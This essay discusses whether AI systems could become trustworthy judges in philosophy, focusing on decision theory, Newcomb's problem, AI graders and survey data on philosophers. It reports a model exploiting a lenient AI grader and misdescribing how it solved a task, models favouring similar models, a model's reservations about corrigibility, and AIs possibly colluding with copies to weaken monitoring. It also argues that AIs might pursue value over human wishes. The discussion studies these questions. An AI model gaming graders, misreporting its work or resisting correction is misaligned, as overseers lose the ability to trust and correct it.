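The ladder works only if the graders at every level can recognize work better than their own. Even if each generation had an independent 90% chance of grading the next one well, ten generations in a row would succeed only about 35% of the time. On Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubts that having AIs evaluate AIs in this way would work as well as the plan needs. He and Bentham's Bulldog also discuss whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy.

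There is some evidence that AIs are biased graders. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models scored their own summaries above others that human annotators considered equally good. A grader with this bias might give the next generation of AIs higher grades for resembling it, even if their philosophy had not improved. However, the study tested summarization, not philosophy, and on the ladder an AI would grade a different AI's work rather than its own.

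Developers could reduce the bias by having models from different companies grade each other, but this may help less than it seems, because a model may also favor the work of other models it rates as similar to itself. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) showed models the answers and reasoning of other models and asked them to rate how similar those models were to themselves. The ratings were generally high, even on a difficult exam where the models' answers often differed.

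The AIs being graded could also learn to please the grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes signs of this in a related version during training on coding tasks. The model's internal activity referred to being graded more often on tasks where an AI grader was easier to exploit, and this increased as training went on, though the model rarely mentioned grading in its visible reasoning. The evidence comes mainly from a tool that translates internal activity into words and can make things up, although a simpler method supported the result. The main effect found was on how the model communicated. That may be a minor problem in coding, where someone can run the program, but a philosophy grader has little to go on except the writing.

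It is also hard to grade reasoning without grading conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a sufficiently wrong answer, such as that the Earth is flat, shows that the reasoning has gone wrong. A committed two-boxer may feel the same way about one-boxing. Since most decision theory specialists take both boxes, a ladder that starts with them might favor CDT at every level, while one that starts with LessWrong regulars might favor its rivals. Agreement between two such ladders would be impressive, much more so than agreement between AIs with similar training and the same first graders.

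Philosophers are now trying something like the first step. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organized an AI Philosophy Competition in 2026, with funding from Forethought, for essays written mainly by AI. A committee of philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, is judging the entries, with results due at the end of January 2027. The rules allow some human guidance, so the essays won't show exactly what AIs can do alone. But entrants had to explain how they produced each essay, which may reveal how much of the quality came from the model. For the ladder, it would be just as useful to know how much the judges agree with one another.

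### Trusting whoever does best on checkable questions

The researcher Carl Shulman has another plan, which doesn't require anyone to recognize good philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different standards of reasoning. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases while another preferred general principles, and they might differ in how they traded simplicity against fit with the data. Developers would then test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. People would keep the AIs that did best and trust their answers to questions that nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan, and suggests combining the views of several top performers so that one AI's quirks matter less.

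The plan can select only for differences that affect the test scores. An AI that follows CDT and one that follows EDT could score equally well at proving theorems and forecasting elections, because neither task involves a choice that somebody has already predicted. The test would then give no reason to prefer either AI. The plan is more useful for priors, because an AI that starts with foolish probabilities will often make worse forecasts. But the plan can't distinguish two priors that differ only about hypotheses that predict the same observations.

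Developers could add tests that involve predictors and copies, but they would have to decide how to score them. An experiment described in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* shows how much this matters. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from the company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. The training scored each attempt by how it would do on average against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Suppose that eight attempts cooperated and eight defected:

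Cooperating: (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15 = −0.07

Defecting: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 1.07

Defecting scores higher, so the training makes defection more common. Once every attempt defects, they all score 0, although they would all have scored 1 by cooperating. If the researchers had scored each attempt against an identical one, cooperating would have scored 1 and defecting 0. The scoring rule determines which decision theory the test favors, and much of the disagreement among philosophers is about which rule to use.

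Bentham's Bulldog admits that reasoning that works on checkable questions might not work on the rest, and that reaching the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He hopes that superintelligent AIs would at least lack the usual human biases. Current models give some reason to doubt how well skill carries over. They are exceptionally good at mathematics, but he ranks them below PhD students in philosophy, though above most undergraduates. That ranking is only his impression, and the competition should provide better evidence.

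### What current models favor

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some test whether an AI model understands the theories, for example by asking what CDT would recommend in a given case. Others ask what the model itself would do. Models that understood the theories better also tended to agree more with EDT.

Anthropic found the same pattern when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't list the test, but Anthropic repeated it in June with Mythos 5 and got the same result. Anthropic also found that a model understood the theories better and agreed with evidential decision theory (EDT) more often when it had more computing time to think.

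But "agreed with EDT" may be misleading. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the earlier system card, people who worked on the test explain that it rarely separates EDT from functional decision theory (FDT), which Soares developed with Yudkowsky. The review adds that Opus 4.7 says no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. Anthropic examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always followed them. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10 of those.

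One of those cases was the blackmail over a possible scandal, in which EDT pays $100 million and FDT refuses. Mythos 5 refused, but it also recognized the case from a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, recalled that they thought refusing was correct, and called refusing the expected answer. So it is hard to tell how much the model was reasoning about the problem and how much it was trying to pass a test.

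*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers. An informal poll, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, reports that all the major models take one box in Newcomb's problem but smoke in the smoking case, a combination FDT recommends.

The study by Kundu and colleagues, from August 2026, tested what nine models do in a prisoner's dilemma when they learn how similar the other player is to them. With no information about similarity, all but one of the models defected almost every time. The researchers then gave similarity scores from 0% to 100%:

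| Models | Response to a higher similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at 80% (70% of the time), and never at 100% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Chose unpredictably throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

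The six models in the top row began to cooperate every time at scores between 60% and 80%. Many models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that it would otherwise defect. With the payoffs from the Kimi experiment and a similarity of s, cooperating is then worth s × 1 − (1 − s) × 1, or 2s − 1, and defecting is worth 0, so cooperation is better if s is above 50%. Kundu and colleagues derive the same threshold for their own game. GPT 5.4 mini instead tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect, as a causal decision theorist would.

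Some of this cooperation had a poor basis. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, which reveal nothing about how another player will choose. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar, much as philosophers' answers to the disease problem depended on wording. AIs may lack some human biases, but these models were clearly sensitive to wording and irrelevant information. Stronger models may do better, since most of those tested were not their developers' strongest.

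### Why capable models lean away from CDT

If better reasoning leads models away from CDT, their opinions are some evidence against it. The effect of thinking time fits this explanation, since a model's training is the same however long it thinks. Oesterheld and colleagues also considered whether all models might share a slight bias toward EDT that more capable models apply more consistently. They found that a model's general capability still predicted its choice in a particular case after they controlled for how well it understood that case.

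But a model that thinks for longer also has more chance to recall what it has read, as Mythos 5 did with the blackmail case. LessWrong users are largely hostile to CDT, and models seem to have absorbed some of their discussions. Fable 5 often added that it preferred LessWrong-style theories in general, and Kimi's alternatives to CDT before its extra training were also mostly of this kind. The correlation between understanding decision theory and disliking CDT is 0.97 among Anthropic's models but 0.55 among OpenAI's. If better reasoning were the whole explanation, the two figures would probably be closer.

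Developers also sometimes train one model on another's output, which could pass on opinions as well as skills. Nobody has shown that this explains the trend, but if it contributes, agreement among models from several companies is weaker evidence than it appears.

The Kimi experiment shows that training can also push a model toward CDT. After training on prisoner's dilemmas, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the question set by Oesterheld and colleagues, about 32% of the answers that had favored only EDT switched to CDT, after subtracting those that moved the other way. Kimi hadn't encountered any new philosophical argument. Its opinion also depended on the wording of the question. After training, it called cooperating with a copy irrational in 18 of 20 answers, but called LessWrong's advice about the same situation irrational in none of 20.

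The researchers chose a very simple setting to produce a large effect with few resources, and they think companies are unlikely to train their products this way. Still, the experiment shows that a model's leanings on decision theory can change for reasons unrelated to which theory is right, so those leanings are weak evidence at present. A more informative test would be to train a capable model on text that never discusses decision theory and then ask it about Newcomb's problem, though removing every trace of the subject would be difficult.

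### When an AI disagrees with the specialists

An AI that defers to humans may favor one-boxing when most specialists favor two-boxing. Under Christiano's proposal, it would act on what people would conclude after idealized reflection, so it could depart from the majority's current opinion, which is only evidence of that conclusion. But an AI that finds an argument convincing will probably expect wiser humans to find it convincing too. It could then follow its own opinion while sincerely believing that it was deferring to humans.

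Whether an AI can reasonably expect specialists to come to agree with it depends on where its opinion came from. If it has found an argument they haven't considered, it can show them the argument and see whether they change their minds. If it has read the same arguments and disagrees because of the mix of text in its training, it has little reason to expect that reflection would change their minds. An AI may not know which case it is in, so it should be less confident than the argument alone would make it.

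Sometimes the AI can act sensibly without settling the disagreement. With the usual prizes in Newcomb's problem, even a very small chance that EDT is right is enough to justify taking one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* quotes a suggestion to replace the $1,000,000 with $1,001. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is then $1 better according to EDT, and two-boxing is $1,000 better according to CDT. An AI that weighs the theories in dollars should take both boxes unless it is more than 99.9% confident in EDT. The same AI could therefore take one box in the original problem and both in this version without changing its opinion of either theory, so its choice in the original problem reveals little about which theory it thinks is correct.

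This kind of hedging is less helpful when a mistake in either direction would be very harmful, as it might be in negotiations with other AIs. If there is time, the AI should then explain the disagreement and let people decide. It should be especially reluctant to make a binding commitment based on its own view, since people couldn't correct that later.

Current models may already be implicitly deferring to philosophers. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem when asked in the ordinary way, but took one box when prompted to ignore the consensus of philosophers and think about its own position. Treating its ordinary answer as independent support for two-boxing would count the philosophers' opinion twice.

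### Reasoning that people can check

Dai's main objection applies even if the ladder or Shulman's plan works. He argues that an AI competent at philosophy would be uncertain whether it should serve humans, so a procedure that made AIs better philosophers might also make them less willing to accept correction. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 generally endorses the document setting out its intended values but has some reservations about the part on corrigibility, which is a faint hint of this effect. But having reservations is very different from resisting correction, and the reservations could have come from its training text.

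Bentham's Bulldog would accept part of Dai's conclusion. He thinks that if what people want conflicts with what is objectively valuable, AIs should generally pursue what is valuable. He disagrees with Dai largely about whether people could know that an AI was competent enough to be trusted with this. A convincing but mistaken AI might pass the same tests as a competent one, and after a handover people might no longer be able to correct it.

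Dai also warns that training for loyalty could distort an AI's philosophical views, and safety training could similarly distort its views on decision theory. Anthropic notes that models inclined toward EDT may cooperate more easily with their own copies, which could make it harder to use them to monitor one another. A developer might sensibly train a model to favor CDT for this reason, but the model's opinion would then reflect the developer's safety concerns and would no longer be evidence about which theory is correct.

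*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, a 2024 competition essay, objects to relying on AI judgments that people can't check. It compares wisdom to the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that immediately suggests promising moves but can't explain them, and argues that early advanced AIs should be more like the part that searches through possible continuations step by step. In its view, they should reason carefully from intuitions people already share and show their work, while people keep making the overall moral judgments. The essay accepts that people might later trust an AI's intuitions, once they were very confident in it.

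This works only if the reasoning an AI shows is the reasoning it uses. Anthropic describes a coding task in which Mythos 5 found the finished solution in the project's history and used it. The model presented its choices as ordinary good engineering, but a tool for reading its internal activity suggested it was trying to match what the grader wanted. Anthropic also found Mythos 5's written reasoning somewhat harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

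Some parts of decision theory are also easier to check than others. In the blackmail case, an AI could show that agents who refuse lose far less on average than agents who pay, and anyone could verify the arithmetic. But it could not prove in the same way that an agent who has already received the message should care about that average. People who rely only on reasoning they can check would still have to judge that premise themselves.

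## The view that there is no correct answer to be competent about

Perhaps no fact makes one prior or decision theory correct. Many people think this about ultimate values. An argument can show someone that two of her goals conflict, or that she has chosen a poor way of reaching one, but it can't prove that she ought to have different goals. If priors and decision theories are partly free choices in the same way, people can still be confused or misinformed when they choose them, but there is no further fact to get right, so it makes little sense to ask whether humans or AIs are better at finding it.

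### What coherence leaves open

Subjective Bayesians have long held this view about priors. They require only that a person's probabilities be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and that she revise them by Bayes' rule. The usual argument for coherence is that someone with incoherent probabilities can accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 60% probability to no rain. She should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

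This argument gives no reason to prefer one coherent prior over another. The two people who watched a coin land heads ten times started with different probabilities that it had two heads, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, but no bookmaker could guarantee a profit from either of them.

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that other appeals to good performance give little more guidance. Some methods are proven to do well in the long run, but the proofs assume that the agent can keep trying, so they don't help if one mistake could be permanent. A good track record is evidence only for someone who already expects the future to work like the past. For example, scientists have so far done well by preferring simpler explanations. The hypothesis that this rule will stop working tomorrow fits that record equally well, and rejecting the hypothesis as needlessly complicated relies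 on the rule itself. *Winning isn't enough* concludes that people have to accept some principles because they find them compelling on reflection, much as they do in ethics.

Objective Bayesians think that rationality requires some of these extra principles. Someone who is sure that the universe began five minutes ago may be perfectly coherent, but she hardly seems as reasonable as everyone else. However, the principles are hard to state. The principle of indifference, for example, gives possibilities equal probability if there is no reason to favor any of them, so its answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. It gives a hidden ball a 1/2 probability of being red if the possibilities are red and not red, but 1/3 if they are red, blue and some other color. The universal prior similarly depends on the choice of programming language.

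The universe has some actual age, and a person who thinks it is five minutes old is presumably wrong. Subjective Bayesians deny that there is one correct prior, but they can agree that some people start closer to the truth than others. So competence still makes sense for priors about matters of fact, even if nobody can measure it. The claim that there is no correct answer is more plausible for decision theory.

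### Each decision theory supplies its own scoring rule

Both sides agree that one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem, and one-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis replied for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had reserved it for irrational people.

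Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must at least admit that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich. He imagined a predictor who promises to leave $1,000,000 for anyone who will choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. Let a be the agent's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and b her probability that it is there if she takes both boxes. Taking both boxes adds $1,000, a thousandth of a million, so EDT favors one-boxing if a is greater than b + 0.001.

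- If a is more than b + 0.001, two-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards two-boxers. But then a is close to 0 and b is close to 1.
- If a is less than b + 0.001, one-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards one-boxers. But then a is close to 1 and b is close to 0.
- If a equals b + 0.001, neither choice is irrational, so nobody gets the million. But then a and b are both 0.

Each case contradicts its own assumption, so the agent could not believe any predictor who made this promise. If an evidential decision theorist expects a choice to make her rich, that expectation is a reason to make the choice, so she can never foresee that an irrational choice will make her rich. A causal decision theorist can foresee this without contradiction. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff.

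A randomized trial wouldn't end it. Suppose a perfect predictor has filled the boxes for 1,000 people, half of whom would take one box. At the last moment the organizers toss a coin for each person, which the predictor didn't foresee, and the coin determines what that person takes. About half the people in each group then have a full opaque box, so the average winnings are:

One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

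Both boxes: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

Scientists randomize to separate what a treatment causes from what is only correlated with it, so causal decision theorists can cite this result as support. Evidential decision theorists can reply that the coin removed the correlation between choice and prediction, and that Newcomb's problem requires that correlation.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a forum essay, generalizes the point. It lists eight things that people might mean by a "better" decision theory. CDT is better in the sense that an agent would do better with it if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice, while EDT is better in the sense that the agents who actually make its recommended choices do better. Other meanings concern which theory a person should adopt, or which one a programmer should build into an AI. The essay argues that once people specify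 what they want from a decision theory, they have nothing left to debate, and it compares the dispute to an argument about the best programming language.

One commenter objects that people could have made a similar claim about materials before modern chemistry, when metalworkers, cooks and alchemists all had their own ways of thinking about them. Chemistry turned out to be far more useful and precise than any of these, and decision theory may make a similar advance. Another commenter seems right to reply that this comparison works only if the goal is to build useful agents, while much of the debate seems to be about what is rational regardless of any such goal.

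Philosophers have also tried to improve the test. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that getting rich in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate evidential decision theory, because its success there doesn't generalize. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents a dialogue in which a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not having it. One-boxers could presumably answer that the million is left out of this measure because the predictor put it there. Both proposals are more careful than counting money, but each still needs a definition of success.

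The lack of a neutral test doesn't prove that there is no right answer. Nobody can find out how many people were in ancient Rome on a particular morning, but there was a definite number. The lack of a test does show that people who believe there is a correct decision theory need some reason other than how much its followers win.

### What counts as a mistake

DiGiovanni calls a concept a "wisdom concept" if people's views on it help define what it means for a decision to be a catastrophic mistake, and nobody can clearly verify which of those views is more correct. He includes decision theory and much of the theory of rational belief among these concepts.

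Suppose an AI refuses to pay in the virus case, and so loses $150 million instead of $100 million. This is a $50 million mistake by causal standards, but by updateless standards the AI may have followed an excellent policy and been unlucky. Even with complete records of the incident, an investigator would need a decision theory to say whether the AI had chosen badly.

DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with two copies of a loyal and extremely capable AI. They keep proposing to ask more copies of themselves to reflect, although they are already trying to reflect. They finally decide to look up their developers' opinions and idealize them, but find that they don't know what "idealize" means. DiGiovanni admits that this is a caricature. But he thinks people can't leave all such questions to later AIs, because the first AIs' attitudes will shape those of their successors. He also suspects that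 views on wisdom concepts are not just preferences in the usual sense.

Carlsmith suggests why people might care how an AI answers a question that has no correct answer. Much philosophy extends familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, as when people ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be several ways to extend existing moral practice to this case, none of them objectively correct, but people may still want an AI to use a particular one because it is, in some sense, theirs. Teaching an AI to do philosophy might then be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. His clearest example is ethics, though he expects some of the same lessons to apply to other philosophical reflection.

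Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on the view that there are no objective moral truths, distinguishes being unsure what one would value after reflection from having under-defined values (*Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, 2022). In a comment addressed to Dai, he draws a related distinction between uncertainty about a problem with an objective solution and indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning. The two can feel alike, but someone who has forgotten which train goes to Boston should check the timetable, while someone who can't decide whether to go may already have all the relevant facts. Gloor suspects that Dai finds metaphilosophy so difficult partly because he mistakes indecision for uncertainty.

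If he is right, an AI can't always hedge between decision theories by giving each a probability of being correct. A 30% probability that EDT is correct makes sense only if something could make EDT correct. The AI might instead weigh the theories by how strongly people are drawn to them, but philosophers cited in *Realism and Rationality*, a forum post, disagree about whether such attitudes can replace probabilities.

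### Authority without expertise

If there is no correct decision theory, humans might still be the right ones to choose one, because the AI acts for them and they live with the results. They would then be competent only in the sense of being entitled to choose, which requires no special skill.

However, the absence of correct answers doesn't by itself imply that humans should decide. *Realism and Rationality* points out that if there are no facts about what anyone should do, it doesn't follow that people should do what they want, any more than that they should open souvenir shops. Defenders of human authority must therefore either hold that there are facts about who has a right to choose but none about which decision theory is right, or admit that they just want humans to choose. That preference may satisfy human designers, but it gives an AI no reason to comply unless they have already made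 it care about what people want.

Objectivists about rationality think there is a correct answer. *Realism and Rationality* leans toward their view, though it grants that facts about what people should do would be strange and that it is unclear how anyone could detect them. It observes that people who ask themselves what to do usually feel that they are looking for an answer, not inventing one. It also argues that the opposing view undermines itself, because if there are no facts about what people should believe, nobody should believe that view either. This may show only that its defenders can't demand agreement, not that they are wrong. But someone unsure which side is right has a reason to keep looking for a correct decision theory, since giving up could be a serious mistake if there is one.

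Even without a correct answer, people can choose badly by their own standards. Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, shows this with a short play about two professors. Professor Causey puts his finger in electrical outlets that have already predicted whether he will:

| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |
| Don't touch | Slightly worse shock | Nothing |

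Touching an outlet is better whatever the outlet predicted, so CDT recommends it, and the outlets predict so well that Causey gets a shock every time. Professor Evidentia wants to give a visitor a painful shock. A device has predicted whether she will, and it gave the visitor 20 shocks last week if it predicted that she wouldn't. Shocking the visitor now can't change what happened last week, but it is good evidence that the visitor escaped those 20 shocks, so EDT recommends it.

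The visitor thinks both professors are irrational, and many readers will agree. But the two situations have the same structure, and almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both professors choose wrongly. Elga thinks people's intuitions mislead them in at least one of the cases, and that supporters of either theory should explain why the opposing intuition is tempting. If someone wants an AI to avoid both kinds of behavior, the AI could point out the conflict and ask which verdict matters more to them. To answer well, they would need some skill at understanding their own commitments rather than at finding the one true theory.

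People also differ, so calling the choice "ours" leaves open whose it is. Carlsmith compares this with the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned to, and doesn't try to settle it. In a comment on his essay, Dai says people seem to face a choice between imposing their own philosophical tradition on everyone else and having AIs reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, perhaps with some compromise. He finds none of these options attractive.

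Compromising between priors is hard because people may also disagree about how to combine them. Suppose an AI gives equal weight to the two people who watched the coin. If it averages their priors and then updates on the ten heads, it gets a probability of about 84% that the coin has two heads. If each person updates first and the AI averages the results, it gets 46%. Averaging the logarithms of their odds gives about 25% whether the AI averages before or after updating, but the two people might not agree to use that method.

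### What the other positions would have to change

Christiano's proposal needs the smallest change. His AI hedges over what people would conclude after reflection, and there can be a fact about what they would conclude even if no conclusion is correct. But designers could no longer assume that reflection leads to one right answer. Gloor distinguishes the pitfalls of reflection, which people could in principle avoid, from judgment calls, which are not bad in themselves but can lead to different results. If reflection involves many judgment calls, equally careful versions of one person might reach different decision theories, and the score U′ would have no single value. Designers would have to decide which version counts, or restrict the AI to actions that all the versions accept.

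Dai assumes in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably cause waste on an astronomical scale. If there is no correct answer, he would have to restate this worry, with "wrong" meaning something like "ideas that people would reject on reflection". The experiments on order and wording would no longer show that philosophers had missed the truth, but they would still matter, because a person whose verdict depends on the order of the questions hasn't made a settled choice that an AI could respect. Dai also hopes for a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing, and there is much less reason to expect one if there is no right way to reflect.

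Designers who favor fixed settings could still use mathematics to find out what a decision theory leads to, but not to prove that it is the right one to install. Waiting would bring them no closer to a correct theory, though it might give them a better idea of what they wanted. The main objection to a small group fixing a decision theory for everyone would then be that the group had no right to do so. The designers would need some form of consent from the people affected, which would be hard to get from people who haven't been born.

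If there are no right answers, Bentham's Bulldog would have to give up the most, because his case for letting AIs judge depends on there being right answers they could come closer to. Agreement among several superintelligent AIs would suggest only that they had started from similar assumptions. AIs could still make better forecasts than people, find conflicts in a person's choices, and work out what she would probably settle on after more thought. But she could understand all of that and still reject the decision theory they recommended without making a mistake.

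## What the split over Newcomb's problem shows

Many of the people who have thought hardest about decision theory give opposite answers to Newcomb's problem, so if there is a correct theory, many of them are wrong about it. They have disagreed from the start. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Spencer quotes Nozick's 1969 remark that almost everyone he asked found the right choice obvious, but they split almost evenly, and each half thought the other was being silly. Unless both halves were right, people's certainty about their answer to this problem is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

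### Who takes one box and who takes two

The best evidence about professional philosophers comes from two surveys. Bourget and Chalmers ran the second in 2020 and describe it in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Of the 7,685 philosophers they invited, 1,785 completed it. Its question on Newcomb's problem was only "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?", with no mention of the prizes or the predictor's accuracy, so respondents had to know the puzzle already. Of the 1,071 who answered, 31% accepted or leaned toward one box, 39% favored two boxes, and 31% gave some other answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. The other 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the issue well enough, a larger number than for any of the other 39 main questions.

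The 2009 survey covered 931 faculty members, mostly at leading departments. PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* show 21% for one box, 31% for two, and 47% for "other". Comparing these figures with the 2020 results doesn't show whether many undecided philosophers made up their minds, because "other" means different things in the two sets. *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), a planning document for the second survey, lists skipping the question and being insufficiently familiar with it among the answers available in 2009. The 2009 results count both as "other", while the 2020 results exclude people who gave either answer. Including those 714 people changes the 2020 figures to 19% for one box, 23% for two, and 58% for "other". The second survey also reached many more departments and made it easier to choose several answers at once.

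Bourget and Chalmers make a fairer comparison by using similar departments and counting answers the same way in both surveys. The share of one-boxers fell from 21.3% to 20.1%, and the share of two-boxers from 31.4% to 31.2%. Among people who answered both surveys, one-boxers fell from 23.1% to 21.7% and two-boxers from 35.0% to 33.5%. The balance hardly changed in 11 years, though some individuals may have switched in each direction.

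Decision theory specialists, meaning respondents who list decision theory as a field they work in, are much less evenly divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post, reports that 73% of them took two boxes and 21% took one, or 35 and 10 people out of only 48. An older post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, gives figures for specialists and philosophy undergraduates in 2009, and for a 2012 survey of LessWrong users.

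| Group | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 40 | 35 |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 198 | 292 |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 8 | 19 |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 334 | 418 |
| Decision theory specialists, 2020 | 10 | 35 |
| LessWrong users, 2012 | 726 | 78 |

Most polls of other people also favor one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews three of them and adds two experiments.

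| Participants | Took one box |
|---|---|
| Readers who wrote to *Scientific American*, 1974 | 483 of 652 (74%) |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson's participants, 1979 | 17 of 19 (89%) |
| Shafir and Tversky's participants, 1992 | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| First new experiment | 84 of 99 (85%) |
| Second new experiment | 31 of 92 (34%) |

The magazine's readers volunteered their opinions after reading an argument for each side, so they were not a random sample. The 1979 participants may have believed that their choice could affect a prediction made earlier. Shafir and Tversky tried to prevent this belief by describing a computer program that based its predictions on an existing database, and a smaller majority of their participants took one box.

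In the new experiments, participants imagined a game show whose host offered them $1,000. A machine that had made 2 million predictions without an error had already sent $1,000,000 to their bank account if it had predicted that they would refuse. Refusing corresponds to taking one box. In the first experiment 85% refused, but in the second 66% took the money. For the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence saying that the machine used information collected before the show, recruited people through a different website, and asked comprehension questions about all four possible outcomes instead of only the two in which the machine was right.

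*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* attributes the reversal mainly to the extra questions. It argues that people tend to treat things that nearly always go together as causally connected, and that thinking about the machine's possible mistakes reminds them that the money is either already in the account or not. A one-boxer could object that these questions draw attention to outcomes that have never happened in 2 million tries. The experiments can't isolate the effect of the questions, because all three changes were made together. They also excluded over 70% of recruits, largely for failing attention and comprehension checks, so the remaining participants may not reason like the general public.

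These results also make it hard to treat popular one-boxing as support for EDT. The paper cites Dilip Ninan's argument that people may be unable to rule out completely that their choice influences the contents of the box. With the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, even a causal decision theorist would take one box if they thought the probability of such influence was above 1 in 1,000.

### The most that a divided group can get right

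If Newcomb's problem has exactly one right answer, a group's accuracy on it is the share of its members who give that answer. It can't be higher than the share who give the more popular answer. The table counts only people who took a side.

| Group | Accuracy if two-boxing is right | Accuracy if one-boxing is right |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2020 | 56% | 44% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2020 | 78% | 22% |
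| LessWrong users, 2012 | 10% | 90% |

Philosophers who took a side therefore did at best slightly better than chance. Specialists may have done much better or much worse. An AI that consulted one of these philosophers at random would get a wrong answer at least 44% of the time, or at least 22% of the time if it consulted a specialist. In Neth's hotel example, an AI unsure whether to book benefits from asking the judge only if the judge's error rate is below about 31%.

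The larger share is a ceiling on accuracy and not an estimate of it. Someone who considers the two answers equally likely should expect specialists to score:

0.5 × 78% + 0.5 × 22% = 50%

The result would be the same if specialists had split differently or had all agreed. Agreement among specialists is encouraging only to someone who already has a reason to think they are reliable about this question.

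The specialists' figures also come from a small sample. If the 48 were a random sample of decision theorists, the usual 95% margin of error on the 73% would be:

1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 48) = 0.126, or about 13 points

The true share of two-boxers among specialists could therefore easily be anywhere from 60% to 86%, which is still a majority. Among those who took a side, 23% of specialists favored one box, compared with 46% of other philosophers, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

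Comparisons between smaller groups are much less reliable. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, written by a convinced one-boxer, tentatively concludes that academic decision theory got worse between the surveys, because two-boxing became more common among specialists at leading departments. But the comparison is between 31 people and 22, and the margin of error on the change is about 25 percentage points.

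Another problem, which the margin doesn't cover, is that respondents chose to take part. Only 23% of the philosophers invited in 2020 completed the survey. Bourget and Chalmers corrected the overall results for respondents' gender and field, which left two-boxers at 55% of those who took a side. They could not correct for every difference between philosophers who answer surveys and those who don't.

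### Why adding opinions helps so little

A well-known argument for trusting majorities goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If each judge has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of 45 judges will be right about 91% of the time, and a larger panel will do even better. If the argument applied to the 2020 survey, an AI could learn a good deal from a crowd of mediocre judges.

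The same assumptions allow a more exact calculation. For someone who starts undecided, each two-boxing vote multiplies the odds that two-boxing is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each one-boxing vote divides them by 1.5. The specialists cast 25 more votes for two boxes than for one:

1.5^25 ≈ 25,000

If the specialists were independent and fairly good judges, their answers would give odds of 25,000 to 1 that two-boxing is right. But if LessWrong users were also independent, and each had only a 55% chance of being right, their survey would give odds of about 10^56 to 1 that one-boxing is right. The two calculations can't both be sound. If there is one right answer, either 78% of the specialists or 90% of the LessWrong users who took a side are wrong. Large groups of independent and fairly good judges almost never fail this badly, so people in at least one of these groups must be making the same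 mistake for the same reasons.

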